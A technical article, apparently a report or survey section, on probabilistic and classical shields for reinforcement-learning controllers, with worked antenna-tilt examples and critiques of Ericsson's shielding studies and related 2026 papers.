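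The standard correction is to divide the permitted error among the transitions. If each interval fails with probability at most $0.01/1875$, the chance that any of them fails is at most 1%, whether or not the failures are independent. Because the sample formula depends on $\delta$ through a logarithm, the number of samples per state-action pair rises only moderately, from 6,623 to 16,044. But the 375 pairs together require about 6 million samples. A single cell reporting every 15 minutes would need 172 years to collect them, even if every pair came up equally often.

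Meggendorfer and colleagues reduce this figure by estimating fewer probabilities and using tighter intervals. They skip actions with only one possible outcome and transitions that cannot affect the requirement. For an action with two outcomes, they estimate only one probability, since the two sum to 1. Together, these changes cut the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude in their tests.

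The other option is to pool data from many cells. If 12,000 cells, the number in KDDI's deployment, each supplied a reading every 15 minutes, 6 million samples would arrive in less than a week. Pooling assumes that all the cells have the same transition probabilities. The model therefore also ignores differences in the cells' hills, buildings and neighbours, and the resulting narrow interval may describe an average that matches no real cell.

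### Interval models and the worst case

An interval MDP stores a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability instead of a single number. To find the worst case, a program treats the choice of probabilities as the move of an opponent, who may pick any values inside the intervals as long as they add up to 1. Suppose an action has three possible outcomes, each with a margin of 0.02:

| Next state | Estimate | Interval | Chance of a violation from there |
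|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage good | 0.90 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Coverage marginal | 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Requirement violated | 0.02 | 0 to 0.04 | 1 |

The estimates give a violation probability of $0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.08 \times 0.20 + 0.02 \times 1 = 4.5\%$. The opponent raises the last probability from 0.02 to 0.04 and lowers the first from 0.90 to 0.88, which increases the violation probability to 6.5%. With a limit of 5%, a shield that used the estimates would allow the action, but one that used the worst case would block it.

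The figures in the last column come from the same calculation applied to later steps. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the general rule as

$$\beta(s) = \min_{a}\ \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\beta(s'),$$

with $\beta(s) = 1$ for states that violate the requirement. The controller picks the safest action $a$, and the opponent then picks the worst distribution $\mu$ from the set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ that the intervals permit. If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, the smallest solution $\beta(s)$ is an upper bound on the violation risk of a controller that always takes the safest action.

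Margins add up over time. If the estimated risk per step is 0.1%, the estimated risk over 20 steps is 2%. With a margin of 0.02, the worst case is 2.1% per step, or 35% over 20 steps. The 6,623 samples that seemed enough for one probability are therefore too few to guarantee a 5% limit over 20 steps.

### Shields learned from data

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* needs known probabilities. Three papers from 2026 replace them with intervals learned from data: one by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen), and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues). The researchers tested their methods on small artificial problems, such as grid mazes and a simulated aircraft, but not on a mobile network.

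| Work | Source of the samples | Known beforehand | Confidence in the model | Scale of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galesloot and colleagues | Fixed batch of records from an existing controller | Which transitions are possible | 90% | 26 to about 118,000 states |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Simulator that can sample any state and action | Which transitions are possible, or the smallest transition probability | 95% | 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action |
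| Brorholt and colleagues | The learner's own exploration | Which transitions are possible | 90% with PAC intervals, none with the default method | 202 to 2,000 states |

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their interval-based shield with one built on plain estimates. The plain version earned high rewards but often missed the required safety probability at small and moderate sample sizes. The interval version met the requirement wherever they could build it. In one of the mazes, too few samples made the intervals so wide that no shield could guarantee the required probability. Their measurements used only 15 test episodes in each of three repetitions. Even if all 45 episodes were safe, they would show only that the safety probability is at least about 94%, at 95% confidence. The guarantee comes from the proof and does not depend on these episodes.

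Ericsson's tilt shield resembles the plain version. Nikou and colleagues attach no confidence measure to their estimated MDP and list guarantees based on such a measure as future work. Their results don't show how far sampling error alone could move the 10% threshold at which the shield blocks an action.

All three papers need some prior knowledge of which transitions are possible, because counting observed transitions cannot prove that an event never happens. An outcome with a 0.1% chance has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore also consider the case where the engineer knows only the minimum probability of any possible transition. Once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed outcomes add up to nearly 1, the remaining probability is smaller than that minimum, so there can be no unseen outcome. In a network, someone would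 have to justify such a minimum for events like a power cut at a neighbouring site.

Learning from a fixed batch of data comes closest to what an operator could do with existing logs. Galesloot and colleagues used such a batch to build a shield and to improve on the controller that had produced the data, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. In their largest test, a maze with two moving ghosts, the worst 1% of shielded runs received more reward than the average unshielded run, for every amount of data. The gains were largest when data was scarce.

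Brorholt and colleagues let the learner explore under a protective shield, which they recompute every 1,000 episodes. At the start every interval is wide, so a cautious shield blocks almost every action, including harmless but untried ones. The learner then never gathers the data that would show they are harmless. To avoid this, the method takes a random action in 5% of steps, chosen from all actions, including blocked ones, so there is no strict limit on violations during training.

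Their default method also gives up the PAC guarantee. It uses linearly updated intervals, which start from an assumed range and narrow with each batch of data. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) found that such intervals can also track a changing environment, where old counts would be misleading. They need less data than PAC intervals but are not guaranteed to contain the true probability. In the aircraft test, 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, although the shield's limit was 5% over 100 steps. The authors explain that the cautious shield favoured the route the learner had found first, because better alternatives still had wide intervals.

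### Simulator, digital twin and live records

In all three papers, the samples and the test came from the same environment, so the results cannot show what happens when a model learned in one environment is used to control another. This is the larger concern for networks. A million simulated transitions narrow the intervals around the simulator's probabilities, but the confidence level does not indicate whether those probabilities match the real network's.

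Ericsson's tilt simulator shows how a simulator can differ from a live network. It places users at random, while real users gather in places such as stations and stadiums. It computes signal loss with the Okumura-Hata model, a formula fitted to measurements that uses distance, frequency and antenna height, and it does not model individual buildings. Nikou and colleagues do not compare the simulator's transitions with those of live cells. The download speeds and congestion figures from Ericsson's live trial in Malaga do not measure the error in the simulator's predictions either.

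A proof made in the simulator gives a weaker guarantee for the network as the gap between the two grows. Let $\eta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the network assign to any set of next states, over all states and actions. Then the chance of a violation within $T$ steps differs between the two by at most $T\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.01, a proof that the risk over 20 steps is below 1% in the simulator shows only that it is below 21% in the network. For a month of 2,880 decisions, $\eta$ would have to be at most about 0.0000035 to add no more than one percentage point. This is a worst-case bound, and errors in a real simulator may partly cancel, but an operator cannot count on that without measurements.

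A digital twin starts from a particular network's sites and terrain, which should make $\eta$ smaller, and engineers can start it in any state, as they can with the simulator. They still need to check it against the network in the same way, but they have the fewest live records for the conditions that are hardest to try on customers.

Live records give the right transition probabilities for the period in which they were collected, if the model keeps the right features, but they cover the state space poorly. A careful controller rarely tilts the antenna far down in a busy cell, so the intervals are widest for the actions whose risk matters most. The network can also drift over months of collection.

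Showing that a simulator is wrong, however, takes far less live data than replacing it. Suppose the simulator gives a 1% chance of low coverage after a tilt change, and live cells show 20 low readings in 400 independent cases. The 99% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 2.6% to 8.5%, which rules out the simulator's figure. Hoeffding's interval is wider, from 0 to 13%, and does not rule it out.

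## Computing a shield and bounding the risk it leaves

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gave the standard way to compute a shield from a model and a requirement. The shield prevents all violations of the requirement.

### The classical construction

The method treats control as a game. The controller picks an action, and the surroundings then pick any outcome that the model permits, however unlikely. An engineer therefore only has to list the possible outcomes, without estimating their probabilities. The algorithm has four steps:

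1. Combine the model with the requirement's automaton, so that each combined state records both the condition of the network and how close the run is to a violation.
2. Remove every state in which the run has already violated the requirement.
3. Remove every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome among the removed states. Repeat this step until it removes nothing more.
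4. In each remaining state, allow exactly those actions whose possible outcomes all remain.

In symbols, let $W_0$ be the set of states left after step 2, and let $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ be the set of states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$. Step 3 computes

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{some action } a \text{ has } \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W_i \,\}$$

until two successive sets are equal. Game theorists call the final set the winning region. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the computing time grows only linearly with the size of the combined model.

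One example is an antenna with four downtilt settings (3°, 5°, 7° and 9°) that can move by one setting between readings, where "up" means towards 3°. Coverage is always high at 3°, but at the other settings the next reading may be high or low. The requirement is the recovery rule from earlier, which forbids two low readings in a row. Each combined state consists of the current tilt and the last reading, and one extra state represents a violation.

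Step 2 removes the violation state. The first pass of step 3 removes 7° and 9° with a low reading, because even tilting up leaves the antenna at a setting where the next reading may be low again. The state "5° with a low reading" survives, since tilting up to 3° guarantees a high one. The second pass removes 9° with a high reading. From there the antenna can only hold or move to 7°, and a low reading at either setting leads to a removed state. The third pass removes nothing, which leaves these allowed actions:

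| Tilt | After a high reading | After a low reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3° | hold, down | impossible in the model |
| 5° | up, hold | up |
| 7° | up | removed in the first pass |
| 9° | removed in the second pass | removed in the first pass |

At 5° with good coverage, the shield blocks "down" even though a violation is at least two readings away, because once a low reading arrives at 7°, no action can guarantee a recovery. The guarantee also depends on where the controller starts. If the antenna is at 9°, an engineer has to move it before switching the shield on.

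Alshiekh and colleagues prove that with this construction, no learner, retrained or not, can cause a violation while the surroundings keep to the model. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if the surroundings could force a violation after it. In their example, a controller fills a 100-litre water tank through a valve that lets in up to 2 litres per second and must keep each new setting for three seconds. The shield prevents the controller from opening the valve above 93 litres, because from 94 litres three seconds of inflow could fill the tank to its limit. The combined model has 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

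If the antenna reports low coverage at 3°, the network's behavior contradicts the model. The construction counts every such case as a win for the controller, so the shield allows all actions from then on. An operator needs a fallback for this case, but can also use the reading as proof that the model is wrong.

### Before the learner or after it

A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of allowed actions. This is easy with some common learning algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, which have variants that accept a list of forbidden actions. A shield placed after the learner lets it propose any action and replaces the unsafe ones. This placement also works with a finished controller that can't take a list as input, such as a supplier's closed product.

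Replacing an action complicates learning because the learner proposes one action and receives the reward for another. Suppose the tilt learner at 5° proposes "down" and the shield substitutes "hold". *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to "hold", the action the antenna carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues also discuss two ways to treat the rejected proposal. The learner can give "down" the same reward, and may then keep proposing it, or it can penalize "down". Neither option guarantees that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

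A learner can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first one allowed. In one test, a robot had to visit two areas while avoiding another moving robot. Only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best route.

If the shield never changes, the learner can treat it as part of the environment. Algorithms that converge on an ordinary MDP therefore still converge, provided the learner observes the shield's state and the shield replaces actions by a fixed rule. A tilt learner that observed the tilt but not the last reading would get inconsistent results from "hold" at 5°, because the shield replaces "hold" there only after a low reading.

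Shields often speed up learning while they are active. Alshiekh and colleagues found that a shielded learner in a simulated driving task improved faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In an Atari game, the shield prevented violations without changing the score.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, also tested what happens when the shield is later removed. Their learners played a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a collision loses the game. They trained one learner without a shield, one with a shield, and two with a shield that also gave a penalty for each blocked action. Each finished policy then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one:

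| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Blocks actions with a risk above 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Same limit, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Limit of 0.5, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

The learner that trained without a shield did best when playing without one, because it had experienced collisions and learned to avoid them. With a shield in place, all four policies won about equally often, and the remaining differences could be due to chance. In this test, the shield prevented collisions during training but did not clearly improve the policy. An operator who trains a controller behind a shield and later switches the shield off may see more violations than if the controller had trained without one.

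### Tolerating some risk

The classical shield treats an event that happens once in ten years like one that happens every day. In the tilt example, suppose that a power fault can cause a low reading at 3° as well. The first pass removes every state with a low reading. No setting guarantees a high reading, so the second pass removes all the other states and no shield exists. Real networks have many faults like this one.

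Even when some states remain in the safe set, the shield may allow few actions. Heck and colleagues tested a classical shield on a small grid with slippery squares and a pit, and it allowed only 2% of the actions a reward-seeking controller proposed.

A risk-tolerant shield uses the probabilities in the MDP. Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest probability of a violation within $h$ steps that any policy can achieve from state $s$. The calculation is the one for interval models, but with a single number for each probability and a fixed number of steps:

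$$x_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,x_{h-1}(s'), \qquad x_h(s) = \min_a x_h(s,a),$$

where violating states have the value 1 and all other states have $x_0 = 0$. The value $x_h(s,a)$ is the risk of taking action $a$ now and behaving as safely as possible afterwards. There are two common ways to turn this value into a decision:

- An absolute threshold allows an action if $x_h(s,a) \le \lambda$. If no action qualifies, Könighofer and colleagues allow the safest one.
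- A relative threshold allows an action if $\delta\,x_h(s,a) \le x_h(s)$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. At $\delta = 0.5$, an action may carry up to twice the risk of the safest one.

The relative threshold always leaves at least one action, but it gives odd results when the lowest available risk is high or zero. If the safest action has a 40% risk, the rule with $\delta = 0.5$ allows actions with up to 80% risk. If the safest action has no risk, the rule blocks every action with any risk, for any positive $\delta$. All four test models of Heck and colleagues had a risk-free policy, so this shield was as strict as the classical one in those tests.

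Both thresholds also consider only the next $h$ steps. If this horizon is too short, the controller can reach a state where every action is dangerous, as the antenna does at 9°.

### Why judging actions singly fails

Suppose an operator accepts a violation probability of 0.1 for a whole run, and the controller makes two decisions. Each time it can choose between a riskless action and one with a risk of 0.06. A shield with $\lambda = 0.1$ allows the risky action both times, because 0.06 is below the limit. A policy that takes it twice has a total risk of

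$$1 - (1-0.06)^2 = 0.1164.$$

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses a similar case with four decisions, where the risky action has a risk of 0.1 each time. A controller has taken this action once without harm and selects it again. The shield could allow it, because a careful controller could still keep the risk of the remaining steps within 0.1, or block it, because the earlier action has used up the allowed risk. The article favors allowing it, but acknowledges that the controller may then take the risky action every time and exceed the limit, with a total risk of 0.344 over the four decisions.

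The article objects to refusing because such a shield blocks actions over past risks that did no harm. This objection is reasonable if the operator cares only about future risk. But if the operator has promised customers at most a 10% chance of a violation per month, the shield has to count risk from the start of the month.

To count from the start, call $x(s,a) - x(s)$ the surplus risk of an action, where $x$ now covers the rest of the run. For any policy,

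$$\text{total risk} = x(s_0) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \big(x(s_k,a_k) - x(s_k)\big)\Big].$$

In the example with two decisions, the first risky action adds 0.06. The second also has a surplus of 0.06, but only 94% of runs get that far, so it adds 0.0564. The sum is again 0.1164.

By the formula, a shield could judge each action separately and still keep the total risk within a limit if it capped each surplus at $1/n$ of the allowance, where $n$ is the number of decisions. For a month of 2,880 tilt decisions and a limit of 1%, the cap is again about 0.0000035, which permits almost no risk. A less strict shield has to track how much risk the controller has already taken.

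### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues asked whether a shield with memory can be both safe and permissive. In their terms, a shield is safe if the total risk stays within the limit whatever policy the controller follows, and permissive if it never changes an action of a policy whose total risk is already within the limit. With a limit of zero, the classical shield has both properties. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a small model in which no shield has both.

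In an antenna-tilt version of their example, each run lasts one day, and busy and quiet days are equally likely. On either kind of day, the controller can choose a cautious tilt, which never causes a violation, or an aggressive tilt, which always does. The limit is 0.5.

| Policy | Busy day | Quiet day | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | aggressive | cautious | 0.5 |
| B | cautious | aggressive | 0.5 |
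| C | aggressive | aggressive | 1 |

Policy A is within the limit, so a permissive shield must allow the aggressive tilt on busy days. Policy B is also within the limit, so the shield must allow the aggressive tilt on quiet days too. But then the shield also leaves policy C unchanged, with a total risk of 1.

Giving the shield memory doesn't help, because A and C make the same choice on a busy day and the shield cannot observe what the controller would have done if the day had been quiet. A program that examined the whole policy in advance could tell A from C, but its result would be a certificate for that one policy rather than a shield.

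### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield has to make some assumption about what the controller would have done in situations that did not occur. The optimistic shield assumes that it would have acted as safely as possible. It adds up the surplus risks along the observed run,

$$R = \sum_{k=0}^{t} p_k\,\big(x(s_k,a_k) - x(s_k)\big),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the run reaches step $k$ as observed. It allows the proposed action as long as $R$ is at most the limit minus $x(s_0)$, and otherwise permits only the safest actions. In the example with two risks of 0.06, it allows the first risky action and blocks the second, which would bring $R$ to 0.1164. On a busy day, the aggressive tilt gives $R = 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, which is just within the limit, and on a quiet day the result is the same. The shield therefore lets policy C through. It never interferes with a policy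 that is within the limit, but it cannot guarantee the limit.

The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour elsewhere. Let $y(s)$ be the highest violation probability that any policy can cause from $s$, and $y(s,a)$ the highest after taking action $a$. The controller earns credit for avoiding the worst,

$$C = \sum_{k=0}^{t} p_k\,\big(y(s_k) - y(s_k,a_k)\big),$$

and the shield allows risky actions only once $C$ reaches $y(s_0)$ minus the limit. With two risks of 0.06, the highest possible total is 0.1164, so the controller needs a credit of 0.0164. The first risky action earns nothing, and the shield replaces it with the riskless one. That earns 0.0564, so the second risky action may go ahead, and the total risk is 0.06. In the example with busy and quiet days, the shield blocks the aggressive tilt on both. The limit always holds, but the shield blocks more than it needs to.

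A saturated shield is a safe shield that cannot allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. One such shield allows the aggressive tilt only on busy days, and another only on quiet days. A third allows it with a probability of up to 30% on busy days and up to 70% on quiet ones, for a total of $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.5$. All three use the whole allowance, and none is mathematically better than the others. An operator could choose based on which kind of day benefits more from the aggressive tilt.

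Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one. They approximate it using a log of earlier runs. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. A program then goes through the log in order and permits each action in the situation where it occurred, if the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The order matters because actions permitted early leave less room under the limit for later ones. If the log begins with an aggressive tilt on a busy day, the shield allows it and later rejects the same tilt on a quiet day.

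The program can also do this while the controller is in use, by checking the blocked actions after each run. It has to wait until the run ends because, if it granted permissions immediately, it would accept the aggressive tilt on whichever kind of day came first, and policy C would pass again.

### What the experiments found

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on four models: the slippery grid, a battery-powered device that handles requests, and two drone deliveries, the larger with about 87,000 states. They tested each model with three controllers (one that only sought reward, one timid and one random) and three limits per controller. The table shows two of these 36 cases, both with the reward-seeking controller. Risk is the probability of a violation within 50 steps, and "allowed" is the share of proposed actions that the shield left unchanged.

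| Shield | Large drone model, limit 20%: risk | Allowed | Battery model, limit 5%: risk | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 100% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 16.0% | 0% | 77.1% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 16.0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| Optimistic | 58.6% | 96.7% | 16.1% | 100% |
| Fixed surplus per action | 13.9% | 91.5% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 74.3% | 5.0% | 84.8% |
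| Built while running | 19.7% | 73.3% | 4.7% | 83.9% |
| Built from a log, ignoring history | 0% | 16.0% | 4.4% | 84.4% |

Despite its bookkeeping, the pessimistic shield did no better than the classical shield. The optimistic shield reached about three times the limit in both cases. Shields built from a log or during operation stayed within the limit, though they used nearly all of it, and they allowed far more actions than the classical shield in the drone model.

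The rule that allows a fixed surplus per action did better than any of them in the drone model, with less risk and more allowed actions. But in the battery model it blocked nothing. It exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 cases, so a good result in one model is weak evidence that it will do well in another.

Building a shield from a log works poorly when situations rarely repeat. With the random controller in the smaller drone model and a limit of 20%, the shield built from a log allowed 72.2% of actions, no more than the classical shield. A version that considered only the current state, not the history, allowed 81.2%. A learner that explores a lot would probably cause the same problem.

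The logs contained a million steps, but in most cases the shields came close to their final performance after 40,000. A tilt controller that decides every 15 minutes would need almost 14 months in one cell to make 40,000 decisions. The log can come from a simulator instead, because the log only determines which permissions the program considers. The risk calculation uses the model, so an unrepresentative log makes the shield less useful but not less safe.

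### Computing cost and online shielding

Once a program has computed the risks, checking an action is fast. In tests by Heck and colleagues, the classical shield handled at least 2,200 checks per second on one processor core, including simulation time. The shield built while running was slower, at 700 checks per second in the worst model, or about 1.4 milliseconds each. On average, that could fit within the loop of an xApp that has 10 milliseconds per cycle. However, checks slow down as runs get longer. The rate fell to 300 per second with 200 steps per run, and a month of tilt decisions has more than 14 times as many steps.

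Computing the risks beforehand for every state of a large model is the larger burden. Könighofer and colleagues avoid this with online shielding, which computes risks only for states the controller could reach soon. In their Snake game, the player chooses a direction only at crossings. While the snake moves along a corridor, a program builds a small model of the next crossing and the following $h$ steps, and calculates the risk of each direction before the snake arrives. If the opponent makes a choice in the meantime, the program can update the calculation.

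With horizons of up to 17 steps, all 200 measured calculations took less than a second. The time grows exponentially with the horizon, so the slowest calculation took about three seconds at 20 steps, and the average was above ten seconds near 30 steps. An earlier shield for a similar game took about six hours to compute in advance for a horizon of ten steps, though the comparison is rough because the games differ.

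Such calculations fit easily into the 15 minutes between a tilt controller's decisions, but not into the loop of an xApp that runs every 10 milliseconds. Even for tilt, the calculations have no guaranteed maximum time, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only where the controller can safely wait. For an antenna, waiting means keeping the current tilt. In the four-setting example, that is unsafe at 5° after a low reading, so the operator would have to choose another default for that case.

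### The objection that nobody has the model

Computing a shield requires knowing what actions can lead to, and operators often turn to reinforcement learning because they lack that knowledge. Alshiekh and colleagues call this requirement the main downside of their approach, but reply that any method requires the same knowledge if the safe choice depends on the state of the environment. Without it, a learner can discover that an action is dangerous only by taking it.

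They add that the model can be much coarser than one used to find the best policy. The shield for the water tank uses the possible rates of inflow and outflow, but not the heater's energy consumption, which the learner has to discover. Similarly, a tilt shield requires information about the settings at which coverage may fail, but not about how much download speed each setting gains.

This reply works well for the classical shield. An engineer who is unsure whether an outcome is possible can add it to the list of possible outcomes, which makes the shield stricter but never less safe. In a mobile network, though, a list that includes every conceivable fault leaves no allowed actions. The operator then needs a risk-tolerant shield, which requires estimated probabilities.

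Heck and colleagues assume that the probabilities are known exactly. This assumption matters most for shields that are close to saturated, because they are designed to use up the whole limit. In the battery model, the shield built from a log reached a risk of 5.0% with a limit of 5%, so slightly underestimating the probability of one transition could put the real system over the limit. An operator who has promised 5%, and whose model error could add two percentage points of risk, would have to compute the shield for a limit of 3%.

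## Shielding an antenna-tilt controller

In 2020 and 2021, researchers at Ericsson published two ways to keep a reinforcement learning agent from harming service when it adjusts antenna tilt. One uses a shield computed from a formula, and the other compares the agent's proposals with those of trusted controllers. Both methods are now dated, but they remain useful because readers can trace each one from the antenna to the result.

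### What a change of tilt does

On flat ground, the centre of an antenna's beam meets the street at a distance of $h/\tan\theta$, where $h$ is the antenna's height and $\theta$ its downtilt. At a height of 32 metres, which both Ericsson studies used, that distance is 1.8 km at 1°, 610 m at 3° and 200 m at 9°. A one-degree step therefore pulls the beam in by more than 900 m when the downtilt goes from 1° to 2°, but by about 8 m when it goes from 15° to 16°.

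Away from the beam's centre the signal weakens. Xu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Site-Specific Cell Shaping*, use a common approximation for the loss in decibels (dB, a logarithmic scale on which 3 dB is about a factor of two):

$$A = 12\left(\frac{\theta - \alpha}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the phone's angle below the horizon as seen from the antenna, and $\beta$ is the vertical beamwidth. With a beamwidth of 10°, the losses at three places are:

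| Place | Angle below the horizon | Loss at 3° tilt | Loss at 9° tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the mast, 200 m | 9° | 4.3 dB | 0 dB |
| Edge of the cell, 610 m | 3° | 0 dB | 4.3 dB |
| Inside another cell, 1.8 km | 1° | 0.5 dB | 7.7 dB |

Tilting the antenna down from 3° to 9° gives the phone near the mast 2.7 times as much power, so the base station can send data to it faster, which raises capacity. It also cuts interference 1.8 km away to about a fifth. But the phone at the edge of the cell gets a weaker signal, and it may lose service if its signal was already weak.

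Xu and colleagues point out that a phone behind a building may depend on a reflected signal, so aiming more power straight at it achieves little, and that the same settings can produce very different results at two sites. These differences are a reason to let a controller learn each site, but they also mean that the controller can't predict which step will open a coverage hole.

A new learner chooses almost at random between tilting up, holding and tilting down, and its choice affects everyone in the cell until the next decision. Neighbouring learners can also do damage together. Suppose two antennas 1.2 km apart both tilt down from 3° to 9°. Phones halfway between them then receive a signal that is 4.3 dB weaker from both sides. If only one antenna had tilted, those phones could have used the other.

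### Ericsson's symbolic shield

Nikou and colleagues built a tool that lets a network engineer select a cell on a map and pick a requirement from a list of temporal-logic formulas. The tool uses that formula and the learner's training records to build the automaton and the companion MDP described earlier. While the learner controls the tilt, the shield blocks any action with at least a 10% probability of leading to a run that violates the formula. The screen shows chosen actions in blue and blocked ones in red, and the engineer can switch the shield off to compare.

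The tests used the simulated city with 7 base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 users. They produced these results:

| Requirement | Measure | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varphi_1$: signal, quality and coverage good at every reading | Safe states | 76% | 81.6% |
| $\varphi_1$ | Cumulative reward | 24,704 | 41,622.5 |
| $\varphi_2$: good coverage, good quality and no overshooting, each at some point | Unsafe states | 994 | 639 |

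For $\varphi_1$, the share of unsafe states fell from 24% to 18.4%, a relative drop of a little under a quarter. For $\varphi_2$, the count fell by 36%, from 994 to 639, but the paper gives no total, so the share can't be calculated. It also doesn't specify whether a state is counted once or at every visit, and it reports no repeated runs, so it's unclear how much of either change is due to chance. *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control*, a shorter demonstration paper by four of the same authors, presents the drop for $\varphi_2$ together with the 68% gain in reward, but the longer paper links that gain to $\varphi_1$.

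The printed reward formula never rises above zero, yet both reward totals are large and positive. The simulation must have used another formula or added a constant. If it added a constant, the 68.5% gain means little, because the percentage depends on that constant. For example, subtracting 20,000 from both totals would leave the difference at 16,918.5 but change the gain to 360%.

The shielded controller also received more reward than the unshielded one, despite having fewer options. An unshielded learner can do anything a shielded one can, so a shield could not have helped a learner that had already found the best policy. The unshielded learner was probably still exploring or had settled on a poor policy. Nikou and colleagues attribute the gain to the shield keeping coverage and quality in desirable ranges, which is consistent with the reward including both.

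### Why violations remained

Ericsson's page about the demonstration describes safety as bounds on KPIs meant "to guarantee that the performance is maintained" in a live network. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that violations became less common in one simulator, where 18.4% of states were still unsafe. The method includes the elements needed for a proof relative to a model, but Nikou and colleagues measured the unsafe states without bounding them and did not derive a limit on the probability of a violation over a whole run.

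The 10% threshold alone could explain all the remaining violations. Suppose the model is perfect and every permitted action has a just under 10% risk of making the next reading unsafe. Safe spells then last about ten readings on average. If unsafe spells last 2.25 readings on average, the share of unsafe readings is $2.25/(10+2.25)$, or about 18.4%.

Errors in the model could also explain them. The companion MDP is built from a finite number of records and leaves out some features, so an action with an estimated risk of 5% may have a true risk of 30%, and the shield would allow it every time.

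Some cells may also have violated the requirement before the shield could act. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation of the same size in which every episode began with random tilts. If coverage in some cell is good only up to 8°, an antenna that starts at 16° and moves one degree at a time gives eight bad readings before it reaches 8°. In an episode of 20 readings, that is 40%, even with a flawless shield. All three actions may also exceed the threshold in such a state, and Nikou and colleagues don't specify what the shield does then.

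Their paper only compares runs with the shield on and off, so a reader can't separate these causes. They note that the threshold could be lowered, even until the shield blocks every action with any risk, but they report no such run. More runs could have separated the causes. If the shielded controller ran inside the estimated MDP instead of the simulator, model error couldn't cause any violations. Starting every run from a state that meets the requirement, and from which the model contains a safe way forward, would remove the inherited violations. Any violations that still occurred in the MDP would be due to the threshold.

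For $\varphi_2$, which is a pure liveness property as printed, the count of 639 unsafe states must rest on some other definition.

Nikou and colleagues left a confidence measure for the MDP to future work, along with repeating the model checking in real time as the learner evolves. Repeating the check matters because the records come from one period of training. If the learner changes afterwards, it may move into states it rarely visited then, where the model has few or no records. Without a new check, the shield keeps using the old estimates for those states.

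### Choosing between a learner and trusted controllers

Aumayr and colleagues define safety without formulas, calling a controller safe if it performs at least as well as a baseline policy, an existing controller that the operator trusts. Their mechanism sits between the learner and the network, collects proposed actions from the learner and one or more baselines, and carries out one of them. They call it a shield, but it comes with no proof about later states, so it is an action filter, meaning a component that blocks or replaces actions using fixed rules or a learned score.

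One baseline was a set of rules from a tilt algorithm already in use, and the other was a neural network trained on records of past tilt changes. The learner observed the tilt and three risk measures, for coverage, capacity and quality, where lower is better. Its discount factor was zero, so it optimized only for the next reading, whereas Nikou and colleagues used 0.9.

Aumayr and colleagues tested two ways to choose between the proposals. One, the state predictor, is a neural network that takes the three risk measures and a proposed action and predicts the three measures at the next reading. The filter carries out the proposal with the best predicted measures. The paper's list of inputs omits the current tilt, although a one-degree step has very different effects at different tilts. Adding other KPIs to the inputs made no noticeable difference to accuracy.

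The other method transfers control gradually. With probability $k$ a baseline decides, and otherwise the learner does. At first $k$ is close to 1. Every $w$ episodes, the program compares the average reward with that of the preceding $w$ episodes and updates

$$k \leftarrow \begin{cases}\max(0,\ k-d) & \text{if the average has not fallen,}\\ k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The tests used $d = 0.1$ and $w = 2$, so the learner makes all decisions after ten passed comparisons, which can take as few as 20 episodes.

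Aumayr and colleagues ran each experiment with six random seeds and published the results as curves. Without a filter, the learner initially earned much less reward than the rule-based baseline, and its risks were higher, most clearly for coverage. With the state predictor, it stayed close to the baseline from the start and did slightly better on coverage early on. With the gradual transfer, it followed the baseline until it had learned enough to earn more reward. The pattern was the same for two learning algorithms, and the filters delayed learning slightly.

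When the filter could use both baselines, the predictor chose usefully between their proposals, even though the neural baseline was weaker in this network. The gradual method chooses a baseline using weights that someone has to set. It learned faster when the rule-based baseline had more weight.

The curves do not show capacity because tilt had no effect on it in any of the experiments. Operators often tilt antennas down to relieve crowded cells, so the simulation left out half of the trade-off that makes the task hard.

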